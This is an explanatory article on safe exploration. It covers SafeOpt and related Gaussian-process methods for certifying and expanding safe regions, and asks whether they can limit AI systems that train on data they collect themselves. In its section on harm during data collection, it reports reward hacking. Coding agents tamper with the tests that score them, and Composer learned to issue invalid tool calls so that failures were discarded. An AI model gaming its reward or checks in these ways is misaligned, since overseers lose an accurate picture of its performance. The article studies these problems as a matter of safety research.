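# Safe-Set Expansion as a Limit on AI Systems That Gather Their Own Data

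## What is safe exploration, and why does it matter for AI that gathers its own data?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial when some trials could do serious harm. For example, after a spinal cord injury, surgeons can implant an array of electrodes along the patient's spine, and a clinician then looks for the stimulation pattern that most helps rehabilitation. The clinician can learn a pattern's effect only by trying it, but some patterns are painful, and some set the rehabilitation back. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes a sensible approach. Similar treatments tend to have similar effects, so the clinician starts close to treatments already known to be safe, and each good result widens the range of treatments to try next.

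Sui and colleagues turned this habit into an algorithm, SafeOpt, and tested it on records of 351 stimulations in rats with spinal injuries. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui et al., 2018) later reported that a successor method had safely and effectively tuned stimulation therapy for human patients in clinical experiments.

Let x be a setting and f(x) the response it produces, such as the activity of a leg muscle. The clinic fixes a safety threshold h, the lowest response that counts as safe, and requires that f(x) ≥ h in every trial. Because f is unknown at the start, the learner does not know which settings meet this requirement. To choose its first trial safely, it needs a seed set, which is one or more settings known to be safe before learning begins. The safe set is the set of settings that the learner currently certifies as safe to try, and safe-set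 expansion is the growth of that set as results come in.

Requiring safety on every single trial is unusual. Ordinary search methods accept bad results early on in exchange for better ones later, and on the rat data a standard optimizer with no safety rule soon crossed the threshold. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) allows a learner to perform poorly while it learns but requires it to be safe throughout. This requirement is somewhat looser than the clinic's, because it caps the expected total cost of each episode (one run from start to reset) rather than the cost of each action. "Safe throughout learning" therefore means slightly different things in different papers.

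*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Any system that learns for itself must sometimes explore, which means taking actions that seem less than ideal on current information because they may teach it something. In a video game, a bad experiment only lowers the score, but a robot helicopter can crash, and other learners can get stuck in a state they cannot leave. Common exploration methods did not account for these dangers. They picked actions at random or treated anything the learner had not yet tried as promising.

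Engineers can rule out the worst mistakes with hand-written rules. For example, a helicopter's software can override the learned controller and climb whenever the ground is too near. Amodei and colleagues say this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but they doubt that anyone could list every possible failure for a system running a power grid. Having a person approve each doubtful action doesn't help much either if the learner explores too often or too quickly for people to judge.

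"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sketches an alternative called bounded exploration, which comes close to safe-set expansion. The learner acts freely inside a region where people know that even the worst action is recoverable or does limited harm. It can also look ahead to check whether an action would lead out of that region, but only if it has a model that can predict the action's effects.

### Policies, states and models of the world

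Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent, an AI system that writes and repairs software by issuing commands, in the standard terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. The agent's environment is a body of code and an isolated container in which the code can run. The state is the condition of that environment at a given moment, including which files exist, what they contain, and which programs are running. An action is one or more tool calls, such as editing a file or running a command. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. Here it is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next action given the task and everything that has happened so far. Training the agent means changing those probabilities.

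The dynamics are how actions change the state. Wendl and colleagues write the next state as an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. A dynamics model is an estimate of that function, used to predict what will follow if the system takes a given action in a given state. It is mostly easy to predict what an action will do to a file on a disk, but harder to predict how an AI system's answer will affect the person reading it.

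Sui and colleagues deliberately consider only decisions that leave the state unchanged, so every trial in the clinical example starts from the same place. When actions change the state, an action can be harmless in itself and still lead to a dangerous state. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws a strong conclusion from this.

 

According to that 2026 paper, uncertainty about the dynamics makes every interaction exploratory, routine ones included, and any of them may end in catastrophe.

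Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the situations it meets later. The cleaning robot may learn on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well, then ruin an office with them. It may also wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen a pet before. Amodei and colleagues stress that such a system may perform badly and wrongly judge that it is doing well, so it gives no warning.

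In these examples the shift comes from outside, because somebody moved the robot. A system that updates its own policy causes the shift itself. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may be unable to predict what an action will do, yet it can calculate how likely each candidate policy is to choose that action. If the environment stays the same, the change in the agent's choices is the only difference between past and future data, so the shift can be measured without a dynamics model. An unchanging environment is a strong assumption for systems that deal with people.

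### The operating envelope

Test pilots have long extended aircraft limits gradually. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and other conditions in which it should be able to fly safely, and envelope expansion means confirming that range step by step. The X-59, an experimental NASA jet designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, first flew in October 2025. NASA's target for the jet was about 925 mph at 55,000 feet. For the second flight, NASA (2026) planned to start by returning to a condition from the first flight, to make sure that the aircraft still behaved as expected after maintenance. The jet would then reach about 230 mph at 12,000 feet, undergo checks, and go on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet.

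By August 2026 the aircraft had made 25 flights and reached its target speed and altitude. Much of the remaining work was in other parts of the envelope, including slow flight at low altitude. NASA's account of the 25th flight (2026) describes how pilots, engineers and maintenance staff reviewed the data between flights. They used a "digital twin", a simulation running alongside the real aircraft, to compare measured loads and stability with the predicted values, and the two matched closely.

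An AI system's verified operating envelope is the range of situations and behaviour within which people have tested and approved it. Drift is movement of the system's data, actions or trained behaviour away from what they verified. The comparison with aviation is helpful, but it makes the AI case look easier than it is in two respects. First, the X-59 team had wind-tunnel results and computer models that predicted what would happen at the next test point. Second, the aircraft stayed the same between flights, apart from repairs and small software adjustments, whereas an AI system that trains on the data it has just recorded has changed by its next run.

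### Systems that gather their own data

In the simplest kind of machine learning, people assemble a data set and a model learns from it, so the model's behavior has no effect on its training data. In self-directed data collection, the system's choices determine which data it later learns from. It acts, records what happened, trains on the record, and acts again with a changed policy, which brings in different data. This loop takes several forms, which differ in who or what a bad trial can harm.

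In active learning, the system chooses which measurement to take next. Sandia National Laboratories' *Physicists employ AI labmates to supercharge LED light control* describes a current example, in which physicists connected an AI agent to optical equipment and had it design an experiment on steering LED light, run it, analyse the result and design the next one. After 300 experiments, which took about five hours, the system steered the light on average 2.2 times more effectively than the team had managed before. One of the physicists had worried that the agent might run endless meaningless experiments. A bad choice may well mostly waste time when the experiment is on a lamp, but the same loop would need a safety threshold if the experiment were on a patient.

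In reinforcement learning in an environment, an AI system practises whole tasks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the infrastructure that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses for this. A model works on a task inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where it reads files, runs commands and sees the output. Software then scores the attempt, for example by the share of tests that the finished code passes. A training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the model's parameters, and the adjusted model makes the next attempts. A single unit of about 160 machines serves some three million sandboxes a day for training and evaluation, so people could watch only a small fraction of the attempts.

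When a model is retrained on deployment records, its training data comes from real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this with its coding model Composer. The company deploys a version of the model, observes how users respond, converts the responses into rewards, and trains on them. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results show no significant regression. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

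Cursor retrains on deployment records because its engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite well but find the programmer much harder to simulate. Models of users exist, but they introduce their own errors. Retraining on deployment records is therefore most attractive where a good dynamics model is missing. This matters for safety because bounded exploration would use such a model to look ahead.

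A system that does not explore and only imitates old behaviour has little chance to improve, though Prinster and colleagues accept that such imitation is safe. There is also evidence that agents that explore too little do worse at later tasks. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in simulated households, science laboratories and crafting games, and measured how much of each environment the agents discovered when left to look around. Agents trained only to complete tasks explored narrowly and repeated themselves. Training that also rewarded discovery made agents more successful at the tasks that followed. Mistakes in these simulations did no harm, but the result gives developers a reason to want more exploration from their agents.

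### Harm during collection and harm from the trained model

An AI system that gathers its own data poses two risks, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other. The system may do harm while it collects data, for example by giving stimulation that hurts a patient or deleting a file that somebody needed. Or it may collect the data without harm but produce a model that does harm later because of what it learned from that data.

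Coding agents show a mild form of the risk during data collection. *What Broke & Why*, a set of practical lessons on this kind of training, warns that an agent free to issue commands will explore dangerous ones.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends filtering the commands an agent may run, even in a sandbox with no internet connection. Huang and colleagues also report that ordinary commands, not intended as sabotage, have crashed the machines the agents were working on. A sandbox keeps most such damage from reaching the outside world, but a system that learns from live users does not have that protection.

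The filter is also meant to stop an agent from tampering with the tests that decide its reward. Inside a sandbox this may injure nobody, but it is recorded as a success, so training makes the agent more likely to do it again. Something similar happened with Cursor's model Composer. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid tool call, so the model learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. No single call did much damage, so a check on each action as it occurred could easily have let all of them through. The problem was the habit, which Cursor removed by counting invalid calls as failures.

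In the clinic, the evidence that the trials are safe also applies to the result, because the search ends with a stimulation setting from the safe set. An AI system that trains on its own records ends with a new policy, which may act in ways that don't appear in those records. Proof that every recorded action was safe would therefore not be enough to prove that the new policy is safe.

Safe-set expansion was designed to prevent harm while a learner collects data. It assumes that the learner has a few safe starting points and a statistical model good enough to estimate how far beyond them it can safely go. Can the same rule limit an AI system that chooses its own training data when nobody has a usable model of how the world responds to that system? If not, what could replace the model?

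## How does a safe region grow only where a model is confident?

To work outwards from safe stimulation patterns as the clinician does, an algorithm must make a prediction for every untried pattern and estimate how far off that prediction may be. A Gaussian process (GP) provides both. Other statistical models could too, but engineers have rarely used them for this. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 studies that tuned real machines with Bayesian optimization, a family of search methods in which a statistical model guides the choice of each trial. Only one study used a model other than a GP.

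### Prediction and uncertainty

A GP starts from a family of functions that f might be, some more probable than others. Before the first trial it usually gives every setting the same expected value, zero, and the same variance. What ties the settings together is the kernel, k(x, x′), which is the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). It fixes how much a result at one setting reveals about another. The squared-exponential kernel is a common choice:

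k(x, x′) = v · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2λ²)

Here v is the prior variance, meaning the spread of plausible values before any trial, and λ is the length scale. Two settings have almost the same value if they are much closer together than λ, and their values are almost unrelated if they are several length scales apart.

Suppose the learner has tried some settings and recorded the results in a list y. The GP's updated prediction at any setting x is then a normal distribution with this mean and variance:

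μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + nI)⁻¹ k(x)

The vector k(x) holds the kernel's values between x and each tried setting, K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of tried settings, n is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The posterior mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the results, whose weights depend on how closely x resembles each tried setting. The posterior standard deviation σ(x) is the uncertainty that remains at x after the trials are taken into account.

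The second formula does not include the results y, so the uncertainty depends on where the trials took place, not on their results. A surprising result shifts the mean, but as long as the kernel stays fixed, the GP's uncertainty is the same as it would have been after an expected result.

From these two numbers come a lower and an upper confidence bound:

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x)

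The width multiplier β sets how many standard deviations of uncertainty the learner allows for. The simplest safety rule is to try x only if the pessimistic prediction ℓ(x) is at least the safety threshold h.

### One observation, worked through

Take a squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1 and prior variance 1, a noise variance of 0.01, and a threshold of h = 0. The learner has made one trial, at x = 0, and measured 1. With a single observation the matrix formulas reduce to ordinary arithmetic:

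μ(x) = exp(−x²/2) / 1.01

σ²(x) = 1 − exp(−x²) / 1.01

| Setting x | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound, β = 2 | Lower bound, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.12 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 | −0.08 | −0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.99 | −1.79 |

With β = 2, the lower bound crosses zero at about x = 0.46, and certification ends there. With β = 3, certification ends at about x = 0.31. The same limits apply on the negative side.

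The mean changes little over this range. At x = 0.5 it is still 0.87, far above the threshold, and under the GP the probability that the setting is unsafe is only about 3%. The rule with β = 2 still excludes the setting because the standard deviation is almost five times as large as at x = 0. The region stops growing because uncertainty increases, even though there is no sign of danger in the data.

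If the learner makes a second trial at x = 0.4, which β = 2 allows, and measures 0.9, the limit on the positive side moves from 0.46 to about 0.88. The trial lowers the mean at this new limit but cuts the standard deviation there by more than half.

The length scale matters as much as β. In the one-observation example, the edge scales with it, so a length scale of 0.5 would end certification at 0.23 and a length scale of 2 would extend it to 0.92. The learner cannot determine from the single measurement which of these is right. Somebody has to choose the kernel beforehand, and overestimating the length scale makes the model overconfident about untried settings.

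### SafeOpt, line by line

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, supplements the GP with a limit on how steeply f can change. It takes a finite list D of candidate settings, a GP prior, a seed set S₀, a threshold h and a Lipschitz constant L. The values of f at any two settings x and x′ differ by at most L · d(x, x′), where d(x, x′) is the distance between them. SafeOpt then repeats the same steps each round.

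**Intervals.** In round t, the algorithm computes the GP's interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every setting and intersects it with the interval from the previous round. (The 2015 paper uses β for the square of this multiplier.) At the start, a seed setting's interval runs from h upwards, because someone has vouched for its safety, and every other setting's interval is unlimited. Intersecting can never widen an interval, so the lower bound ℓₜ(x) never falls, the upper bound uₜ(x) never rises, and a setting that SafeOpt has certified stays certified. This simplifies the proofs, but if unlucky noise pushes a lower bound too high, later measurements cannot bring it down.

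**Safe set.** The new safe set is

Sₜ = all x′ in D for which some x in Sₜ₋₁ has ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

The rule takes the lowest plausible value of a setting already in the safe set and subtracts the largest possible drop between that setting and x′. If the result still meets the threshold h, x′ is safe. A lower bound that exceeds h by some margin therefore certifies every setting within a distance of that margin divided by L.

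**Expanders** are safe settings worth measuring because a good result would enlarge the safe set. SafeOpt finds them by running the same test with the upper bound in place of the lower one. A safe setting x is an expander if at least one setting x′ outside the safe set satisfies uₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. This means x′ would become safe if x turned out to have its highest plausible value, uₜ(x).

Other settings are worth measuring because they might be the best. A safe setting x is a **potential maximizer** if its upper bound uₜ(x) is at least as high as the largest lower bound anywhere in the safe set. Every other safe setting has an upper bound below some other safe setting's lower bound, so it can't be the best if the bounds hold.

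The algorithm measures whichever expander or potential maximizer has the widest confidence interval, where the width is wₜ(x) = uₜ(x) − ℓₜ(x). It then updates the GP with the result and begins the next round.

The algorithm uses the optimistic bounds only to choose which safe setting to measure next. It adds a setting to the safe set based on the pessimistic bound alone, so a wrong guess about where the set can grow wastes a trial but endangers nobody.

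Measuring expanders can help even when they have little chance of being the best setting. Sui and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which always picks the safe setting with the highest upper bound, on 100 random functions with 100 different starting points for each. On average it ended further from the best reachable value than SafeOpt did, because it sometimes neglected edge settings that scored only just above the threshold but had to be measured to reach better ones.

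The same paper applies the method to film recommendations, using ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. A film counted as unsafe for a user who rated it below the overall average. The GP compared films by features extracted from other users' ratings, rather than by physical distance. One user had given *Return of the Jedi* five points. Starting from that film, SafeOpt proposed *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above the average. A standard optimizer with no safety rule proposed *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave* and then *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user had rated below the average. Across all users, SafeOpt also made unsafe recommendations, but very rarely.

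### Following the region until it stalls

In the worked example, the seed at x = 0 has a lower bound of exactly 0 before the first trial, so only the seed itself is certified safe. The measurement of 1 raises its lower bound to 0.79. With L = 1, f can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance. Since the threshold is 0, every point within 0.79 of the seed is now certified safe.

This is well beyond the 0.46 that the GP allowed by itself. At x = 0.79 the GP's lower bound is about −0.65, so the certificate there comes entirely from the Lipschitz constant. L = 1 is a strong assumption, because about a third of the functions in the example kernel's family have a slope steeper than 1 at any given point. With L = 2, the same measurement would certify settings only up to 0.40 away.

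SafeOpt goes to the edge next. The interval at x = 0 is only 0.40 wide, while the interval at x = 0.79 runs from about −0.65 to 2.10. Both settings are expanders, so the wider one wins. (The edge at −0.79 has an equal claim, but it is enough to follow one side.)

Suppose the trial at 0.79 brings the lower bound there to 0.5. Settings up to 0.79 + 0.5 = 1.29 become safe. The learner then tries 1.29 and gets a lower bound of 0.1, so the region extends only to 1.39. The steps shrink from 0.79 to 0.5 to 0.1 because each step is as long as the margin at the current edge, so the region grows more slowly as it nears the threshold.

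The region may now stall for either of two reasons. The true value at 1.29 might be 0.3, with the lower bound low mostly because of noise. The upper bound then still allows for growth past the edge, so the setting remains an expander, and repeated trials there could raise the lower bound to, say, 0.28 and move the edge to 1.57. Alternatively, the true value might be close to 0.1, in which case more trials would narrow the interval but barely extend the region. If f drops to 0 at x = 1.39, no number of trials will take the region past that point, and before long even a result as high as the upper bound would not add any setting outside the region.

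### What the theorem promises

The guarantee for SafeOpt rests on these assumptions:

1. The seed set contains at least one setting, and all its settings really are safe.
2. The function f has a bounded RKHS norm with respect to the chosen kernel, and the learner has an upper limit B on that norm.
3. The function is Lipschitz continuous, and the learner has a valid constant L.
4. The noise averages zero whatever has happened before, and large errors are rare. The 2015 proof assumes a fixed limit on the noise. Later versions require only that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution of known scale R.

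The RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space) norm measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. The space consists of sums of kernel-shaped bumps and the limits of such sums, and a function has a large norm if it needs large bumps that nearly cancel each other. With the kernel of the worked example, a function can take the value 1 at two settings half a unit apart with a norm of 1.03, but it needs a norm of at least 4.1 to go from 1 to −1 over the same distance. A norm limit of B = 2 therefore rules out that drop before the learner takes any measurements.

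Given these assumptions, Sui and colleagues prove that two guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every trial is safe, however long the run, and after a finite number of trials the algorithm can identify a setting whose value is within ε of the best it could safely have reached. The user chooses both the failure probability δ and the accuracy ε.

All of this requires the right β. An ordinary interval of two standard deviations applies to one setting at one moment. If the GP prior were true, a setting that only just passed the test with β = 2 would be unsafe about one time in 44, and a long run may contain many such settings. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, note that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each round, not over the whole run. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe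 Bayesian Optimization*, explain that the proof needs intervals that contain f at every setting and in every round simultaneously. They also point out that f is a fixed function here, not a random draw, so the probability refers only to the noise in the data.

A formula that meets this demand, and that most later analyses use, is

βₜ = B + R · √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

γₜ₋₁ is the most information that t − 1 measurements could yield about the function. It grows with the number of trials, though slowly for the usual kernels, so β grows too. A complex function, noisy measurements and a strict δ all widen the intervals and slow the expansion. In practice, most users have set β to 2 or 3, so the proof no longer applies.

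Once the intervals hold, safety takes three inequalities. Let x′ be any setting that the algorithm has added to the safe set, and let x be the setting that certified it. Then

h ≤ ℓₜ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≤ f(x′)

The first inequality is the admission rule. The second holds because f(x) lies above its lower bound, and the third because f cannot fall faster than L allows. So f(x′) ≥ h, and x′ is safe. If the assumptions are true, the risk δ comes entirely from the second inequality, which can fail if an interval does not contain the true value of f. The argument does not quantify the risk if any assumption is false.

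The proof that the region keeps growing is just as short in outline, and Sui and three co-authors give it in full in their 2018 paper. Suppose the safe set stays the same over a stretch of rounds. Intervals only shrink, so no new expanders appear, and since the algorithm always measures the candidate with the widest interval, every expander's interval eventually becomes narrower than ε. Now suppose some safe setting z could still certify a setting x′ outside the safe set with ε to spare, so that f(z) − ε − L · d(z, x′) ≥ h. The upper bound at z is at least f(z), so z counts as an expander, and its interval is narrower than ε. Its lower bound is then at least f(z) − ε, which is enough to certify x′. The safe set would therefore have grown, contradicting the assumption that it stayed the same.

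Because D is finite, this can happen only a finite number of times. The number of trials that the theorem allows for is the smallest t that satisfies

t / (βₜ² γₜ) ≥ C · (N + 1) / ε²

where N is the number of settings in the largest region the learner could ever certify, and C depends only on the noise. Halving ε makes the right-hand side four times as large, and the number of trials rises by more than that because β and γ grow too. The factor N is there because the proof allows for the worst case, in which each long batch of measurements adds a single new setting. The bound is thus a statement that the search ends, and a poor forecast of how long it will take.

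### The reachable set

The theorem compares SafeOpt with the best setting it could safely have reached, which may be much worse than the best safe setting there is. To define the difference, Sui and colleagues imagine a learner that has measured f to within ε everywhere in a set S. Such a learner could certify

Rε(S) = S, together with all x for which some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h

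The reachable set is the result of applying this operation to the seed set repeatedly until nothing changes. If the confidence intervals contain the true values, SafeOpt eventually certifies everything reachable with error ε and never certifies anything outside the set reachable with no error.

The safe region can never expand across an unsafe gap. Suppose f is safe from 0 to 1.39, dips below the threshold until x = 2, and is safe again from 2 to 3, where it also takes its highest values. A certificate covers every setting within some radius of the one it is based on. To reach x = 2 from the left, that radius would have to span the gap, so the certificate would also cover the unsafe settings there. A certificate built on true bounds is never wrong, so no such certificate can exist. The same argument works in any number of dimensions, where the region can grow around an obstacle only if there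 is a safe path around it.

Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2023) state as a formal result in *GoSafeOpt* that if the best safe setting is out of SafeOpt's reach at the start, it stays out of reach in every later round, however much data SafeOpt gathers. The outcome of the search therefore depends heavily on the seed set. A second seed on the far side of the gap would add a second region, but the user gets no sign that anything is missing without it.

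This impossibility comes from the Lipschitz rule. A GP could in principle be confident on the far side of a gap if its kernel encoded a strong pattern. With a periodic kernel, for instance, a good result at one setting is also evidence about the setting one full period away. With a kernel like the squared-exponential, however, confidence falls with distance from the data. In the one-observation example, the lower bound at x = 3 is −1.99, almost the same as before the observation.

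GoSafe and its successor GoSafeOpt look for separate safe regions by starting risky trials and interrupting them if necessary. They apply to machines whose controllers have adjustable settings. During ordinary safe trials, the learner records each state the machine passes through and the controller settings in use. Those settings serve as a backup for that state, because they are known to keep the machine safe from there. When the known safe region has stopped growing, the learner tries settings from outside it and checks the machine's state at short intervals. It lets the trial continue only while some backup has a safety margin large enough to cover both the distance between the machine's current state and the backup's recorded state and the furthest the machine could move before the next check. Otherwise it switches to the backup with the most margin. If the trial finishes without a switch,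 the new settings are safe, and ordinary expansion can start from them.

Sukhija and colleagues compared SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt on a simulated robot arm with two adjustable settings. An exhaustive search, possible only in simulation, had shown that the safe settings formed separate regions. After 200 trials, SafeOpt had barely improved on its starting point, while GoSafeOpt had crossed into the other region and come within 0.007 of the best value from the exhaustive search. On average, 99.9% of GoSafeOpt's trials were safe, against 100% for SafeOpt. The unsafe trials happened during ordinary expansion in the new region, not during the jumps between regions, so SafeOpt might have had them too if it had started there. In a second task, with four settings, a conventional optimizer that only discourages unsafe trials did about as well as GoSafeOpt but averaged more than fifteen unsafe trials,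 while GoSafeOpt made none.

The extra reach requires more assumptions. The learner must be able to measure the machine's state often, and it needs a known limit on how far the state can move between measurements. Safety must also depend on the worst moment of a trial, such as the closest approach to a wall, rather than on a total that builds up. These conditions suit a robot arm moving towards a wall, but they would not help with a stimulation pattern that hurts from the first pulse.

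### Other versions of the method

According to Stenger and colleagues, SafeOpt-style confidence bounds are still the most popular way to identify a safe set. Many later algorithms change only one part of SafeOpt. For example, the 2025 paper *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* keeps the expanders, the maximizers and the choice of the most uncertain candidate, and replaces only the confidence intervals so that they cover other kinds of measurement noise.

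The most common change is to drop the Lipschitz constant and certify a setting whenever the GP's own lower bound clears the threshold, as in the worked example. Sui and colleagues mentioned this option in 2015, and Berkenkamp and colleagues adopted it for flying robots because a suitable constant is hard to find. A constant that is too large restricts the search unnecessarily, while one that is too small admits unsafe settings. The kernel already contains assumptions about smoothness, which engineers find easier to specify. The theorem's safety guarantee still applies, since a setting whose lower bound is above h is safe as long as the confidence interval contains the true value. The exploration guarantee is harder to preserve, and Berkenkamp and colleagues do not prove that their version explores everything within reach. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*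 (2026) certifies settings in the same way.

Without L, an expander needs a new definition too. Usually, a setting x counts as an expander if adding an imaginary good result at x to the GP would make further settings pass the test. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes expanders this way. The calculation is slow because the algorithm has to repeat it for each candidate.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also separated safety from performance. The original algorithm measures both with a single function f, which works for a clinic that wants a strong muscle response and regards a weak one as harmful. But a robot's controller may follow a path closely on average and still swing too far at one corner, so their version models performance and each safety requirement as separate functions, and admits a setting only if it passes every safety test. In one experiment with a small four-rotor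 aircraft, they went back to a single function and required only that performance not fall much below that of the starting controller. The algorithm adjusted two controller settings over 30 flights, none of them unsafe, although the range deliberately included values certain to cause a crash. It first made several trials close to the seed, then moved outwards in larger steps, and finally tried many similar settings near the best one.

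In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) choose each expanding trial by how much it would reveal about whether settings outside the region are safe, rather than by where the interval is widest. Uncertainty about a setting inside the region is only a rough guide to this. If measurements are much noisier in one part of the region than in another, the GP remains uncertain about the noisy part, and the widest-interval rule keeps returning there although each result reveals very little. Their algorithm considers pairs of settings, a safe one x and another one z, and calculates how much a measurement at x would tell the learner about whether z is safe. It then measures at the x from the pair with the highest value. The method needs no Lipschitz constant and no finite list of settings. They also prove that the safe set grows to the largest region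 the learner could hope to certify, although they define that region using the GP instead of the Lipschitz rule.

StageOpt, the 2018 successor to SafeOpt, works in two stages. It first measures only expanders, until the safe region stops growing or the time for this stage runs out. It then searches for the best setting inside the region with an ordinary optimizer. SafeOpt has to compare the uncertainty of a safety measurement with that of a performance measurement in every round, which makes little sense if one is a temperature and the other a gripping force. StageOpt avoids this comparison by separating the stages. A clinic, for example, could spend the first weeks checking only whether each stimulation is comfortable. In simulations, StageOpt expanded the region at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner.

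The clinical test of StageOpt had one patient, with paralysis in all four limbs, who completed 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. The physicians were confident that the algorithm had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 rounds, and after about 400 its choices surpassed the best pattern the physicians had found. It tried no unsafe pattern. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats the patient's response to a given pattern as fixed for the entire period, even though rehabilitation aims to change that response.

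## What changes when every action moves the system to a new state?

SafeOpt relies on every trial starting from the same place, as trials in the clinic do. But a vehicle's next action starts wherever the last one left it, so a place can be harmless in itself and still be a trap. A rover that rolls into a crater with level ground at the bottom may suffer no damage, but if the walls are too steep to climb, it will never get out.

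### Reachability and returnability

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to this problem with an algorithm called SafeMDP. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a system whose next state depends only on its present state and the action taken. In SafeMDP, the number of states is finite and the learner can predict exactly where each action leads, but it has to learn which states are safe. It uses a GP to estimate the safety function f(s), and a state s is safe in itself if f(s) ≥ h.

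Let B be the set of states that the rover may currently visit, and let S be the set of states that the Lipschitz rule certifies as safe in themselves. Two more sets deal with movement:

Reach(B) = B, together with every state that a single action can reach from some state in B

Ret(S, B) = B, together with every state in S from which some action leads into B

Ret covers only one-step return trips. To find longer ones, the algorithm applies Ret again with the result in place of B, and repeats until it adds no more states. The final set contains every state with a path back to B that runs only through certified states. A state in this set is called returnable, and the rover may visit a new state only if it is certified, reachable and returnable.

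Suppose the rover may visit only its base, and the GP has certified three more places: a ledge, a ramp and a pit. From the base the rover can drop to the ledge or into the pit. From the ledge it can only go on to the ramp, and from the ramp it can drive back to the base. Nothing leads out of the pit. The first pass adds the ramp, the second adds the ledge, and no pass adds the pit. The rover may therefore go to the ledge, because it can return by the ramp, but it must stay out of the pit even though the ground there is safe.

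SafeMDP measures only expanders, the most uncertain first, and travels to each by the shortest safe path. SafeOpt's guarantee still holds and now covers every state along the way, but the learner can eventually certify only the region it can safely reach and return from. The seed set must also let the rover travel between any two of its states without leaving the set, so a single state is enough if the rover can stay there.

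Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital model of real Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and they set the safety threshold at 25°. One corner of the map had a hill too steep to climb, and another had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition never tried a steep slope but soon got stuck. A version with the return condition but no slope limit drove over the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

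This test covered one stretch of terrain, and the researchers had to tune the GP by hand to make exploration both safe and useful. They also used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires.

### Lyapunov functions and regions of attraction

SafeMDP has to know where every action leads. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, relaxed this requirement for machines that engineers can already model roughly. If the machine takes action u in state x, then

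next state = m(x, u) + g(x, u)

where m is a model that engineers derive from physics beforehand, and g is the model's unknown error. A GP learns the error from observed transitions. The combined model then gives a prediction μ(x, u) for the next state and an uncertainty σ(x, u).

Safety here means being able to recover. For example, a self-driving car should always be able to get back to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. A region of attraction is a set of states from which a machine following a given policy will recover, meaning that if it starts inside the region, it never leaves and eventually settles at the target.

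To find such a region without simulating every possible future, control engineers use a Lyapunov function V(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, energy is a good candidate. If, for some number c, the policy's action lowers V from every state with V(x) ≤ c except the target, the machine can't leave this set of states, because V would have to rise above c. Since V keeps falling, the machine also approaches the target. Checking single steps is therefore enough to establish safety for all later time.

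With an uncertain model, V has to fall even in the worst plausible case:

V(μ(x, u)) + L_V · βσ(x, u) < V(x)

Here L_V limits how fast V can change with the state. A computer can check this inequality only at the points of a grid, so the actual test also requires a margin proportional to the grid spacing to cover the states in between.

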